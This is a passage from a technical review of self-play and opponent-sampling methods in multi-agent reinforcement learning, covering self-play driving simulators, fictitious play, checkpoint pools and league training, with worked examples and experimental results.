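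On this account, population size matters most in the middle of training. A beginner can improve against almost anyone, and near the top there are fewer styles to cover. But the guarantee is hard to use. Czarnecki and colleagues show that games with many moves have extremely long cycles, so a complete layer could be far too large to store. A practical population can only sample the layer's main styles, which is why they recommend actively diversifying the population. Their analysis concerns zero-sum games, and it is an open question whether drone racing has the same structure.

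### Learning to drive among copies

The strongest case for pure self-play in a control task comes from simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple without recordings of human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users each. A single network with six million parameters controls the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

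Each agent starts at a random place on one of eight synthetic maps and has to reach a series of waypoints. Its reward combines progress to the goals with penalties for collisions, poor lane position, traffic violations and harsh acceleration. The weights of these terms vary at random from agent to agent. Every agent observes its own weights, so the network can learn a different driving style for each setting. Agents don't observe each other's weights or destinations. The learner therefore has to cope with some agents that drive cautiously, others that tend to run red lights, and a few that drive against the traffic.

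A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the stated cost of less than $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000. Most of this driving is uneventful, because competent drivers mostly follow lanes. The training procedure therefore discards up to 80% of the samples, those whose estimated advantage is close to zero, and concentrates on moments when the choice of action made a difference.

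Some skills took a long time to appear. In one test, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million state transitions, the agents left their lanes and crashed. After 1 billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. They merged reliably from the far lane only after 100 billion.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without retraining, and report that it beat the best specialist system on each. In these benchmarks, the policy drove among vehicles controlled by other programs instead of copies of itself. In CARLA, those vehicles follow hand-written rules. In nuPlan and Waymax, which start from recorded traffic, they follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that mainly adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and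 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. After reviewing the Waymax collisions, the team attributed 104 to unavoidable behaviour by the other vehicles, 78 to scenarios that began with a collision already under way, and five to avoidable mistakes by the policy.

In the best-known result, the policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. The paper cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. The comparison favours the policy because it was tested among copies of itself, with every vehicle's reward weights set to favour safety. The team also reduced the random disturbances and let the agents act more often than in training. The result is good evidence that the policy can drive safely among careful copies of itself, but it is not an estimate of how often the policy would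 crash among people.

### An attempt to reproduce the result

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) applied Gigaflow's approach to a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy on a real car. They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, on a single graphics processor. The Transformer trained on 57 years of driving and the simpler Deep Sets network on 630. Both did much worse than Gigaflow on CARLA's driving score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions.

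| Test | Gigaflow | Transformer | Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard routes, driving score | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| LAV routes in CARLA, driving score | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| Longest6 routes in CARLA, driving score | 92 | 23 | 18 |
| Waymax, scenarios with a collision | 0.43% | 2.20% | 4.32% |

The map, networks and amount of experience all differ, so this is not a clean replication. The low CARLA scores also come more from breaking traffic rules than from crashes. The Transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did there, but it often ignored stop signs, and its reward did not penalize this. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of its red-light violations. Most came from a difference between CARLA's rule and the one used in training, but in 16% the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, where the training reward did not penalize it.

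Sisask and colleagues tested right of way by placing two copies of the policy on a collision course in 63 scenarios, with one car on a main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, even though the stop line required the other car to yield. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scenario. The copies had learned their own convention. A human driver on the side road would expect to wait, and might be puzzled to see the other car stop.

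The dependence on familiar partners also appears in CARLA. Sometimes the policy pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, and then neither moved again. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this kind of problem as a main obstacle to using self-play policies on real roads, where a driver that only maximizes its reward may be unpredictable to people.

Training on more maps and adding human demonstrations can also narrow the gap. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested self-play policies among vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. Policies trained on ten maps collided in 46.6% of scenarios, compared with 7.6% for those trained on 50,000 maps, so some of the apparent overfitting to opponents may be overfitting to the training maps. For policies trained on 100 maps, 30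 minutes of human demonstrations cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8%.

A separate limitation is that Gigaflow's agents receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few if any on-board sensors can supply such data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) begins to address this with a simulator that lets policies train from simplified images.

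### Many styles in one network

Gigaflow's road users behave so differently that one might call them a population. At iteration $k$, the learner meets opponents

$$\pi_{\theta_k}(a \mid o, c), \qquad c \sim P(c),$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the current weights of the network, $o$ for what the opponent observes, and $c$ for its type and reward weights. Each draw of $c$ gives a different opponent. In the racing example, one setting might produce the aggressive racer, another the cautious one and a third the patient one. The learner would then face a whole layer at once, and could not satisfy its objective by switching from one style to the next.

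Sisask and colleagues found that their randomized rewards produced different drivers to some extent. Each car's penalty for collisions was a random number between 0 and 1. Pairs in which both cars had a penalty below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the cars had such a low penalty, though fewer than one pair in five includes such a car. The penalty for leaving the road, however, affected behaviour only below about 0.25, and above that value all cars avoided the edge equally well.

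These measurements show that the styles differ, but not that they make the learner robust. There are also good reasons to expect less from them than from a population of separate policies. All the styles share the weights $\theta_k$, so one update changes every opponent, and a strategy that the network loses is gone from all of them, whereas a pool of checkpoints would preserve it. Shared weights also make it easy for all styles to adopt the same convention, such as the odd rule for giving way in Tartu. *SHRED* (2026) adds that Gigaflow's vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share the same motion model and method of choosing goals.

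The reward terms that designers choose also limit how varied the drivers can be. Gigaflow has reckless drivers that are penalized little for collisions, but none that are rewarded for causing them. Conditioning therefore gives pure self-play much of the variety of a population at any one moment, but without past policies or independently trained members. Researchers could measure how much this matters by training one policy among conditioned copies of itself and another among separately trained drivers, with the same amount of experience, and testing both in traffic that neither has encountered.

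### Policy gradients against game-theoretic methods

Agents in driving tasks can mostly succeed together, so their rewards give them little reason to exploit each other. Researchers have long assumed that self-play does worse in games with strictly opposed interests and hidden information, where a predictable player loses, and have built special methods for such games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) tested that assumption.

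The comparison used five two-player games. One is a version of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. The other four are phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, board games in which neither player sees the other's moves, each played under two different rules for what happens when a player picks an occupied cell. In each game, players can face between 6 and 27 million distinguishable situations. That is small enough to compute exploitability exactly, so the comparison does not depend on the quality of a trained exploiter. Exploitability is scaled here from 0 at equilibrium to 1 for a policy that a perfect opponent always beats.

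The study compared seven algorithms. Three are ordinary policy gradient methods in which one network plays both sides: PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). The others included neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which is based on fictitious play, and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which is based on double oracle. Double oracle builds a pool of policies by repeatedly adding a best response to the equilibrium mixture of the policies already in it. For each game, the study ran every algorithm with 50 settings and three random seeds per setting, then ran the five best settings with ten new seeds. Across all games, this came to 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

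The three policy gradient methods performed best, with roughly equal results. NFSP matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and PSRO usually did much worse. In phantom tic-tac-toe, PSRO's median exploitability over 50 settings was 0.99, and only a tenth of the settings got below 0.79. In the "abrupt" version of dark hex, where picking an occupied cell costs the player a turn, the corresponding figures were 1.00 and 0.75. MMD reached about 0.14 and 0.20 in these games, according to a check of the code.

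Slow convergence is part of the problem with the older methods. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play in tabular form, with exact best responses and no neural networks. After 512 iterations, its exploitability in phantom tic-tac-toe was still 0.10, while the best tabular method they tried had reached 0.0004. A deep learning version has to approximately solve a whole reinforcement learning problem at each iteration.

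### How regularization damps the cycle

The explanation lies in the update rule. In each situation, MMD picks the new policy by solving

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t).$$

The first term favours actions with a high estimated value $q(a)$. KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the second term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference $\rho$, often the policy that chooses uniformly at random. The third term keeps the new policy close to the old one. The counterparts of these terms in PPO are, respectively, the advantage, an optional entropy bonus that rewards randomness, and clipping.

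Rock-paper-scissors shows why the second term matters. Let $A$ be the payoff table and $d$ the vector of the learner's three probabilities, each minus one third. Against its own copy, the values of the three options are $Ad$. A gradient step without regularization changes $d$ to $d + \eta A d$. The change is at right angles to $d$, so the policy spirals outwards as in matching pennies, and each step multiplies the squared distance by $1 + 3\eta^2$. Starting from 40% rock and 30% each of the others, with $\eta = 0.1$, the policy stops playing one option altogether after just over 100 steps.

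Now add a pull of strength $\alpha$ towards the uniform policy, as a simple stand-in for the entropy bonus:

$$d \leftarrow d + \eta(Ad - \alpha d), \qquad \|d\|^2 \leftarrow \left[(1-\eta\alpha)^2 + 3\eta^2\right]\|d\|^2.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and the same step size, the factor in brackets is 0.9904. The policy now spirals inwards, and after 500 steps the distance has shrunk to 9% of its initial value. But the pull must be strong enough for the step size. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the policy spirals inwards only if $\eta$ is below about 0.007.

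Consistent with this, Rudolph and colleagues found that the policy gradient methods they tested did best on average with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the default for PPO in seven popular software libraries is between 0 and 0.01. Earlier studies may have found PPO easy to exploit only because they used too little entropy.

Regularization can shift the learner's target away from the equilibrium of the original game. This does no harm in rock-paper-scissors, where the uniform policy is the equilibrium. In general, MMD with a uniform reference settles on probabilities proportional to $e^{q(a)/\alpha}$. If one of two actions is better by 0.1, the policy chooses it 88% of the time with $\alpha = 0.05$, but only 62% of the time with $\alpha = 0.2$. A racing drone that picked the worse line through a gate 38% of the time would not be competitive.

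In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) prove that one policy gradient method in self-play approaches an equilibrium of the regularized game. The proof covers only two-player zero-sum games. "Best-iterate" means that the result applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last.

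Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, and longer training might change the ranking. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the choice of opponents, because NFSP and PSRO learned their best responses with DQN, a method that estimates the value of each action, while the self-play agents used policy gradients. A PSRO built on well-tuned PPO might have done better. The study did not include PPO with past checkpoints, the version that most robotics teams would consider. The results do show that any comparison should include well-tuned pure self-play, and that poor results from an untuned version are weak evidence against it.

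### When the current copy is enough

Pure self-play is a sensible choice when skill matters more than style and the finished policy will mostly meet copies of itself. For example, if one policy will drive every car in a traffic simulator, then self-evaluation is the right test, and Gigaflow's 3 million km between incidents is a relevant figure. In two-player zero-sum games, enough entropy can also limit cycling, at least in games the size of phantom tic-tac-toe. Strong policies still need to be tested for weaknesses, since attackers have beaten even superhuman Go programs that learned by self-play.

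The current copy is a weaker training opponent for a drone that will race unfamiliar opponents. Entropy makes the copy less predictable, but it is unlikely to produce a rival that consistently follows a different convention for who yields at a gate. Four-drone racing is also general-sum, so neither the proof by Liu and colleagues nor the exploitability results apply to it directly.

A team can check for both problems without changing how it trains. If the latest policy loses to its own earlier checkpoints, it has been forgetting, and the natural remedy is to train against an average of its past policies. If it beats all of them but collides with policies from a separate run, it has more likely learned a private convention. Older checkpoints may well follow the same convention, so adding them to the opponent pool may not help much.

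## Training against past checkpoints

The idea of training against an opponent's whole history is older than neural networks. In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play as a way to find equilibria. Two players meet again and again. Each assumes that the other draws its choices from a fixed distribution, estimates this distribution from the choices made so far, and plays the best response to it. If $\beta_i^k$ is player $i$'s choice in round $k$, the rule is

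$$\bar{\pi}_{-i}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\beta_{-i}^{k}, \qquad \beta_i^{t+1} \in BR_i\left(\bar{\pi}_{-i}^{\,t}\right).$$

Each new choice moves the average less than the one before it:

$$\bar{\pi}_i^{\,t+1} = \bar{\pi}_i^{\,t} + \frac{1}{t+1}\left(\beta_i^{t+1} - \bar{\pi}_i^{\,t}\right).$$

The nth choice makes up only 1/n of the average when it is added, so each player faces a target that moves more and more slowly, even if the other player's choices keep changing sharply.

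### Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose both players start with rock and, when two options are equally good, switch to the one they have not just played. They then always make the same choice, so one table covers both.

| Round | Choice | Rock–paper–scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1–0–0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1–1–0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 1–2–0 | 0.33 |
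| 4 | Scissors | 1–2–1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1–2–2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1–2–3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Rock | 2–2–3 | 0.14 |
| 8 | Rock | 3–2–3 | 0.13 |
| 9 | Rock | 4–2–3 | 0.11 |
| 10 | Paper | 4–3–3 | 0.10 |

After ten rounds the average is 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, and after 100 rounds it is 34%, 33% and 33%. The individual choices never converge, and each one is a pure strategy with an exploitability of 1. For example, an opponent who knew that paper was coming in round 10 would win with scissors.

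Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but her theorem doesn't guarantee that they do so quickly. If the players in the example stick with their current choice when two options tie, their runs of rock, paper and scissors grow longer and longer. Exploitability is then 0.30 after ten rounds and 0.08 after 100. It takes about 6,600 rounds to fall to 0.01, a level the other tie-breaking rule reaches in 100. Exploitability after $t$ rounds is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

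*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) mentions Samuel Karlin's long-standing conjecture that $1/\sqrt{t}$ is the general convergence rate of fictitious play. In 2014, Daskalakis and Pan published a counterexample to the strong version, which allows any tie-breaking rule, so convergence can be slower than $1/\sqrt{t}$. Fictitious play also progressed slowly in the phantom tic-tac-toe experiment of Rudolph and colleagues, which is consistent with this result.

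### Other kinds of games

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that the averages need not converge when the game is not zero-sum. In a version of his example, each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Middle | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 |
| Bottom | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

The players start at top-centre. The column player prefers right against top, so play moves to top-right. The row player then prefers middle, the column player answers with left, and play returns to top-centre through bottom-left and bottom-centre. Each stage lasts longer than the one before, by enough that the average strategies never converge. Choosing at random is an equilibrium, in which each player averages 1 per round. The cycle avoids the cells where both players get 0, so together they score 3 per round instead of 2.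 Failing to converge is therefore not always bad for the players, but it leaves an engineer without a settled policy to deploy.

Fictitious play's convergence guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not extend to three players. Suppose Shapley's game had a third player who makes no decisions and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. The game would then be zero-sum, but the original two players would cycle exactly as before because their own payoffs are unchanged.

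*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) cites the result that fictitious play converges in potential games with any number of players. In such a game, one function rises whenever any player improves its own payoff by changing strategy alone. The simplest case is a team whose members all receive the same reward. A series of these improvements can't return to the strategies it started from, because the function would have to rise at every step and still end at its starting value.

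Racing doesn't fit this description. A leading drone trying to block its pursuer gains by moving onto the pursuer's line, the pursuer then gains by switching to another line, and the two can repeat this indefinitely. An equilibrium would also be less useful in a four-drone race than in a duel. *Colosseum RL* (Shmakov, Lanier and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a three-player poker game with an equilibrium in which two players lose money to the third. Neither of the two can do better by changing strategy alone, but both could gain by changing together.

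### Fictitious self-play

In Brown's procedure, a player makes one choice per round. In a game with many moves, that choice must be a complete plan for every situation that might arise, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver worked out how to run the same procedure one situation at a time.

The averaging takes some care. Suppose a poker player uses one of two policies with equal probability. Policy 1 reaches a certain situation in 10% of its games and always bets there. Policy 2 reaches it in 90% of its games and always folds. A simple average of the two betting probabilities is 50%, but in that situation the player actually bets only 10% of the time, because it usually got there by following policy 2. The correct average gives each policy a weight $x(s)$, the chance that the player's own decisions lead to situation $s$:

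$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{x_1(s)\,\pi_1(a \mid s) + x_2(s)\,\pi_2(a \mid s)}{x_1(s) + x_2(s)}.$$

This exact method still has to work through the whole game at every iteration. Fictitious self-play replaces its two steps with machine learning. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response from games against the opponents' average policies, and supervised learning fits a model of the agent's own average behaviour to a record of its past actions.

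The convergence proof tolerates errors in both steps if they fade over time. The learner can also start each iteration from its previous reply. If that reply was within $\epsilon$ of the best one and the opponent's average then moves by a step of size $\alpha$, the reply is still within $\epsilon + \alpha(R - \epsilon)$ of the best in a two-player zero-sum game, where $R$ is the largest possible difference in payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, where $R = 2$, a perfect reply is still within 0.02 of the best after a step of size 0.01. The 2015 paper left open whether a fixed amount of computation per iteration is enough to guarantee convergence.

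The learned version was more useful in larger games. Heinrich and colleagues tested it on the last betting round of a poker game with about 10 million states, of which the players can distinguish only around 4,000. With realistic assumptions about the players' cards, the learned version's exploitability (summed over both players) was 0.11 after 30 seconds, while the exact method's was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. In a tiny game with six cards, the exact method was clearly better.

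### Two networks and two memories

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), the version that Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, gives each agent two networks with different jobs.

| | Best-response network | Average-policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Recent games, including rewards | The agent's own past best-response actions |
| Memory | New experience overwrites the oldest | A random sample of the whole history |
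| Method | DQN | Imitation |
| Purpose | Finds out what beats the others' current average | Serves as the finished policy |

The average-policy memory uses reservoir sampling. Once the memory is full, each new action enters with a probability that falls over time and, if it enters, replaces a random entry. After $n$ actions, a memory with room for $M$ holds each action with probability $M/n$, regardless of its age.

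At the start of each game, the agent follows its best-response network with probability $\eta$, typically 0.1, and its average network otherwise. If it always followed the average network, it would produce no best-response actions to imitate, but if it followed the best-response network too often, its opponents would again face a rapidly changing strategy.

Heinrich and Silver tested these choices in Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck. NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, about what the exact method achieves after 1,000 iterations. Progress stalled at $\eta = 0.5$, and learning diverged when the average-policy memory kept only recent actions.

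DQN agents that always played their latest strategy did not approach an equilibrium. A second network recorded the average of their play without affecting it, and that average did not approach an equilibrium either. So averaging a policy's history after the fact isn't enough, and the agents have to play against something close to that average while they learn.

In limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized poker game, NFSP lost to the three best programs of a 2014 competition by 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. During training, the average policy improved fairly steadily, while the best-response network's results fluctuated like the choices in the rock-paper-scissors table.

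### Keeping only the latest network

Checkpoint self-play produces an average opponent without a second network. The training program saves copies of the policy and draws one as the opponent at the start of each match. If all copies are equally likely to be drawn and the chosen copy plays the whole match, the opponent plays exactly the average of the saved policies. The weights $x(s)$ don't need to be calculated separately, because each checkpoint plays whole games and reaches each situation as often as it naturally would.

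The learner then improves against this mixture, for example with PPO, but it never learns the average of its own past policies. After training, the team keeps the latest network and usually discards the rest. Robinson's theorem concerns the averages, so it does not guarantee anything about this network. If training stopped after round 10 of the table, fictitious play would return the 40-30-30 mixture, with an exploitability of 0.1, while keeping only the latest choice would return paper, with an exploitability of 1.

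The learners also differ from Brown's players because their checkpoints are rarely full best responses. Each checkpoint is typically a few updates better than the last. Geles et al. and Shmakov et al. still call their checkpoint methods fictitious self-play, so a reader can't tell from the name alone whether a system learned an average policy.

A team could recover some of what is lost by keeping the whole pool and drawing a random checkpoint before each match. That may be acceptable in a card game, but on a racetrack it would sometimes send out an early checkpoint that can't get through the gates. Imitating the average can also fail in continuous control, because many control policies output a single preferred action with some random noise around it. If half the checkpoints pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to imitate them all this way may steer between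 the two paths, toward the obstacle.

Past opponents still reduce forgetting, because they keep old skills relevant to the learner's objective,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k)\, J(\pi, \pi_k),$$

where $P(k)$ is the probability of drawing checkpoint $k$ and $J(\pi, \pi_k)$ is the learner's average return against it. In pure self-play, a learner that forgets how to beat scissors pays no price until scissors comes back. With scissors in the pool, it starts losing matches at once. The price depends on how many checkpoints share the forgotten style. With 55 equally likely checkpoints, going from always beating one of them to always losing costs only 1.8 percentage points of the average win rate. If a third of the pool plays that way, it costs 33 points.

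Training against past checkpoints can't produce a policy that beats every opponent when no such policy exists. Against a pool with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, every choice has an average payoff of zero, so training doesn't favor any of them.

### Which checkpoint to draw

The simplest formula for $P(k)$ is uniform, $P(k) = 1/K$. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) generalized it by drawing opponents for version $v$ of the policy uniformly from versions $\delta v$ to $v$, where the cut-off $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $\delta = 0$ uses the whole history, $\delta = 0.5$ the newer half and $\delta = 1$ only the latest version.

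Over a whole training run, uniform sampling uses older checkpoints in more matches because they have been in the pool for longer. If the pool gains one checkpoint at regular intervals until it has 55, the first takes part in 8.4% of all matches and the last in 0.03%. Hernandez and colleagues worried that learners would spend too much time against nearly random early policies, and proposed weighting each checkpoint roughly by the inverse square of its age. This evens out the total number of matches per checkpoint, but at any given time it concentrates matches on the newest ones. With 55 checkpoints, if the newest counts as one step old, it gets 61% of the matches and the next one 15%.

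Another approach is to play a fixed share of training games against the latest copy. According to Hernandez and colleagues, OpenAI Five, which played the team video game *Dota 2*, used the latest copy in 80% of its games and past versions in the other 20%. It played more often against the past versions from which it still had most to learn. A split like this also keeps most of the experience that pure self-play provides. In a two-player game, it yields 1.8 usable records per match on average, compared with 2 in pure self-play and 1 when the opponent is always frozen.

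For their racing drones, Geles and colleagues chose a power law that favours newer checkpoints more gently:

$$P(k) = \frac{k^{0.9}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} j^{0.9}}.$$

The oldest checkpoint is $k = 1$ and the newest is $k = K$. Saving a checkpoint every 100 iterations gives about 55 by the end of training. The table compares the rules at that point.

| Rule | Newest checkpoint | Oldest checkpoint | Newest ten together |
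|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8% | 1.8% | 18% |
| Power law, exponent 0.9 | 3.4% | 0.09% | 31% |
| Uniform over the newer half | 3.6% | 0% | 36% |
| 80% latest, 20% spread evenly over the rest | 80% | 0.37% | 83% |
| Inverse square of age | 61% | 0.02% | 95% |

The power law is much closer to uniform sampling than to pure self-play. The older half of the pool (27 checkpoints) still gets 26% of the draws. If each of a drone's three opponents is an independent draw, about 60% of races include at least one from that half. Geles and colleagues keep the old checkpoints so that the learner does not forget how to handle weaker opponents. This makes sense in racing, since the drones of Pasumarti and colleagues crashed in physical races against an opponent that flew badly. But the learner may gain little from very early checkpoints, because it no longer has to avoid an opponent that has crashed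 before the first gate.

None of these formulas takes the learner's results into account. Prioritized sampling does, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for *StarCraft II*, used two versions of it. Let $x$ be the learner's current win rate against a checkpoint. One version weights the checkpoint by $(1-x)^p$, which favours opponents that still beat the learner, and a larger $p$ makes the preference stronger. The other uses $x(1-x)$, which favours evenly matched ones. Dividing each weight by the sum of all weights gives the probabilities. For a pool of three checkpoints:

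| Learner's win rate | $(1-x)$ | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.7% | 0.9% | 20.9% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 23.4% | 58.1% |
| 0.1 | 60.0% | 75.7% | 20.9% |

With $p = 2$, three matches in four are against the opponent the learner almost never beats. This weighting suits a strong policy with one remaining weakness, but a beginner would learn little from such matches. The $x(1-x)$ rule avoids this problem by giving the most weight to matches whose outcome is uncertain.

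Both rules give a weight of zero to a checkpoint that the learner always beats. If the learner later forgets how to beat it, the recorded win rate stays at 100% and the learner never plays it again, unless the program occasionally tests old opponents or sets a minimum probability for each checkpoint.

Win rates are also hard to use in racing. Four drones share a race, so a team would have to define a win against a single opponent, perhaps as finishing ahead of it. A checkpoint that the learner always outruns but often hits at the first gate might get too little weight. If safety matters, the crash rate against each checkpoint could replace $1-x$.

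### Experiments with the sampling rule

Bansal and colleagues compared four values of $\delta$ in simulated sumo, in which two robots try to knock each other over or push each other out of a ring. The robots were humanoids in one version and four-legged "ants" in the other. For each body, they trained one agent per value of $\delta$ with PPO and had the agents fight each other at many points during training. The table shows each agent's average results against the other three. The remaining matches were draws.

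| Opponents in training | Humanoid: won / lost | Ant: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only ($\delta = 1$) | 25% / 53% | 34% / 41% |
| Newest fifth ($\delta = 0.8$) | 40% / 40% | 36% / 42% |
| Newer half ($\delta = 0.5$) | 63% / 17% | 36% / 41% |
| Whole history ($\delta = 0$) | 35% / 54% | 50% / 32% |

For humanoids, sampling opponents from the newer half of the checkpoints worked best by far, and sampling from the whole history did little better than using only the latest version. For ants, the whole history worked best and the other three options were about equal. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the earliest opponents explain the difference. An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so an agent learns nothing from fighting it, whereas an untrained ant in a small ring is still a reasonable opponent. A racing drone is probably more like the humanoid because it also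 has to learn basic control before it can compete. This is a reason to give its oldest checkpoints less weight.

Training against old opponents also made learning more stable when two separate learners trained together. When two ants raced to opposite ends of a field, training each only against the other's latest version let one gain an advantage early in training, and the other never recovered.

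Hernandez and colleagues used a game with stronger cycles, a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors. Each player remembers the last three rounds, and the player with the higher total score wins. They saved 100 checkpoints from each training run and played them all against each other. In an ideal run, each checkpoint would beat all earlier ones.

Pure self-play produced checkpoints that beat their immediate predecessors but alternately won and lost against older ones. With $\delta = 0.5$, the policy beat the checkpoints in its training window and lost to those just outside it. Training against the whole history came close to the ideal. Policies trained with the inverse-square rule cycled, which is unsurprising because over 80% of their matches were against the newest three checkpoints.

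The results differed when Hernandez and colleagues compared each method's checkpoints as a group, letting each side choose the best mixture of its own. Pure self-play did slightly better than training against the whole history, and all methods ended up about equal. They suggest this is because pure self-play quickly passes through rock, paper and scissors, and a mixture of these three is hard to beat. The group can therefore be strong even if every member is easy to exploit, but that strength matters little to a team that deploys only the latest network.

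Both studies have limits. Hernandez and colleagues report win rates from single training runs with 30 matches per pairing, and Bansal and colleagues describe one agent per setting. Stronger regularization might also have helped pure self-play and reduced the advantage of training against past opponents. Bansal and colleagues used no entropy bonus, and Hernandez and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01, well below the range that worked best for Rudolph and colleagues in other games.

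In other games, past opponents have not helped at all, as in the card-game study and in Gomoku. For Gomoku, *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* trained one agent against random past copies of itself, one against the latest copy, and one against the best copy so far. The first agent lost slightly more often than it won against each of the other two, but only the difference against the agent trained on the best copy is clearly larger than the statistical error.

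Shmakov and colleagues' four-player experiment is closer to a drone race in its number of opponents. In *Tron*, each player leaves a wall behind it and is eliminated on hitting one. The researchers trained four agents against past checkpoints, with opponents split 80/20 between the latest copy and up to 15 older ones. They trained two more against a single frozen copy, replacing it whenever the learner reached a target win rate. The agents trained against past checkpoints came third, fifth, seventh and ninth in a ranking of twelve agents based on pairwise results, and those trained against a single copy came fourth and sixth. Larger pools of checkpoints did not give consistently better results than small ones.

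Two agents trained only against simple scripted players took the first two places in the tournament. They faced familiar opponents, because the tournament included those scripted players, and training lasted only 2.7 million time steps. Shmakov and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Still, the result suggests that a learner's own past checkpoints are not always the best training opponents.

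Bansal and colleagues found the same limitation. Agents that trained for a long time in one run became good against their particular opponent but did not generalize to opponents from runs with other random seeds. The researchers therefore trained three policies at once and drew each one's opponents from the present and past versions of all three. In humanoid sumo, the best policy from this pool clearly outperformed the best of three trained separately. In ant sumo there was little difference, perhaps because ants from different runs behaved similarly.

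## League training with fixed opponent pools and exploiters

Past checkpoints share the learner's habits. If every drone in the pool keeps left at a gate, no sampling rule can produce an opponent that keeps right. League training adds opponents from outside the learner's training history.

A learner seldom discovers a very different style by itself, because a new style usually does worse than the old one until the learner has practised it. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from AlphaStar. An agent that fights well with ground units would lose matches if it built aircraft and handled them clumsily, so training steers it back to ground units. DeepMind (2019) called this a vicious cycle in which the agent abandons a valid strategy and gets no practice at it, which makes the strategy look even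 less effective.

Researchers use the word "league" for two designs. With a fixed pool, a team collects and freezes some outside policies before training, and only one policy learns. In a learning population, other agents keep training to find the main policy's weaknesses. A fixed pool takes far less compute, but its members can't adapt to the learner.

### Fixed pools

A team can fill an opponent pool with hand-written programs, policies from separate training runs, imitations of human players or policies published by others. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) used two of these sources in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* to train agents for MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which workers gather resources, construct buildings and produce three kinds of soldier.

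Their learner played 56 matches at a time. In 40 of them it played against scripted programs, which became harder over five phases of training. In the other 16 it played against a league of one published neural-network policy and up to eight snapshots of the learner. The training program saved a snapshot every 200 updates. When it had nine, it deleted the one that the learner beat most often, but it never deleted the published policy. Prioritized sampling selected evenly matched opponents more often, and a tenth of the draws were uniform so that every opponent could still be drawn.

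How much the outsiders influence the learner depends on their share of the matches, $\lambda$. If $\pi_k$ are the learner's checkpoints and $\mu_m$ the outside policies, the learner maximizes

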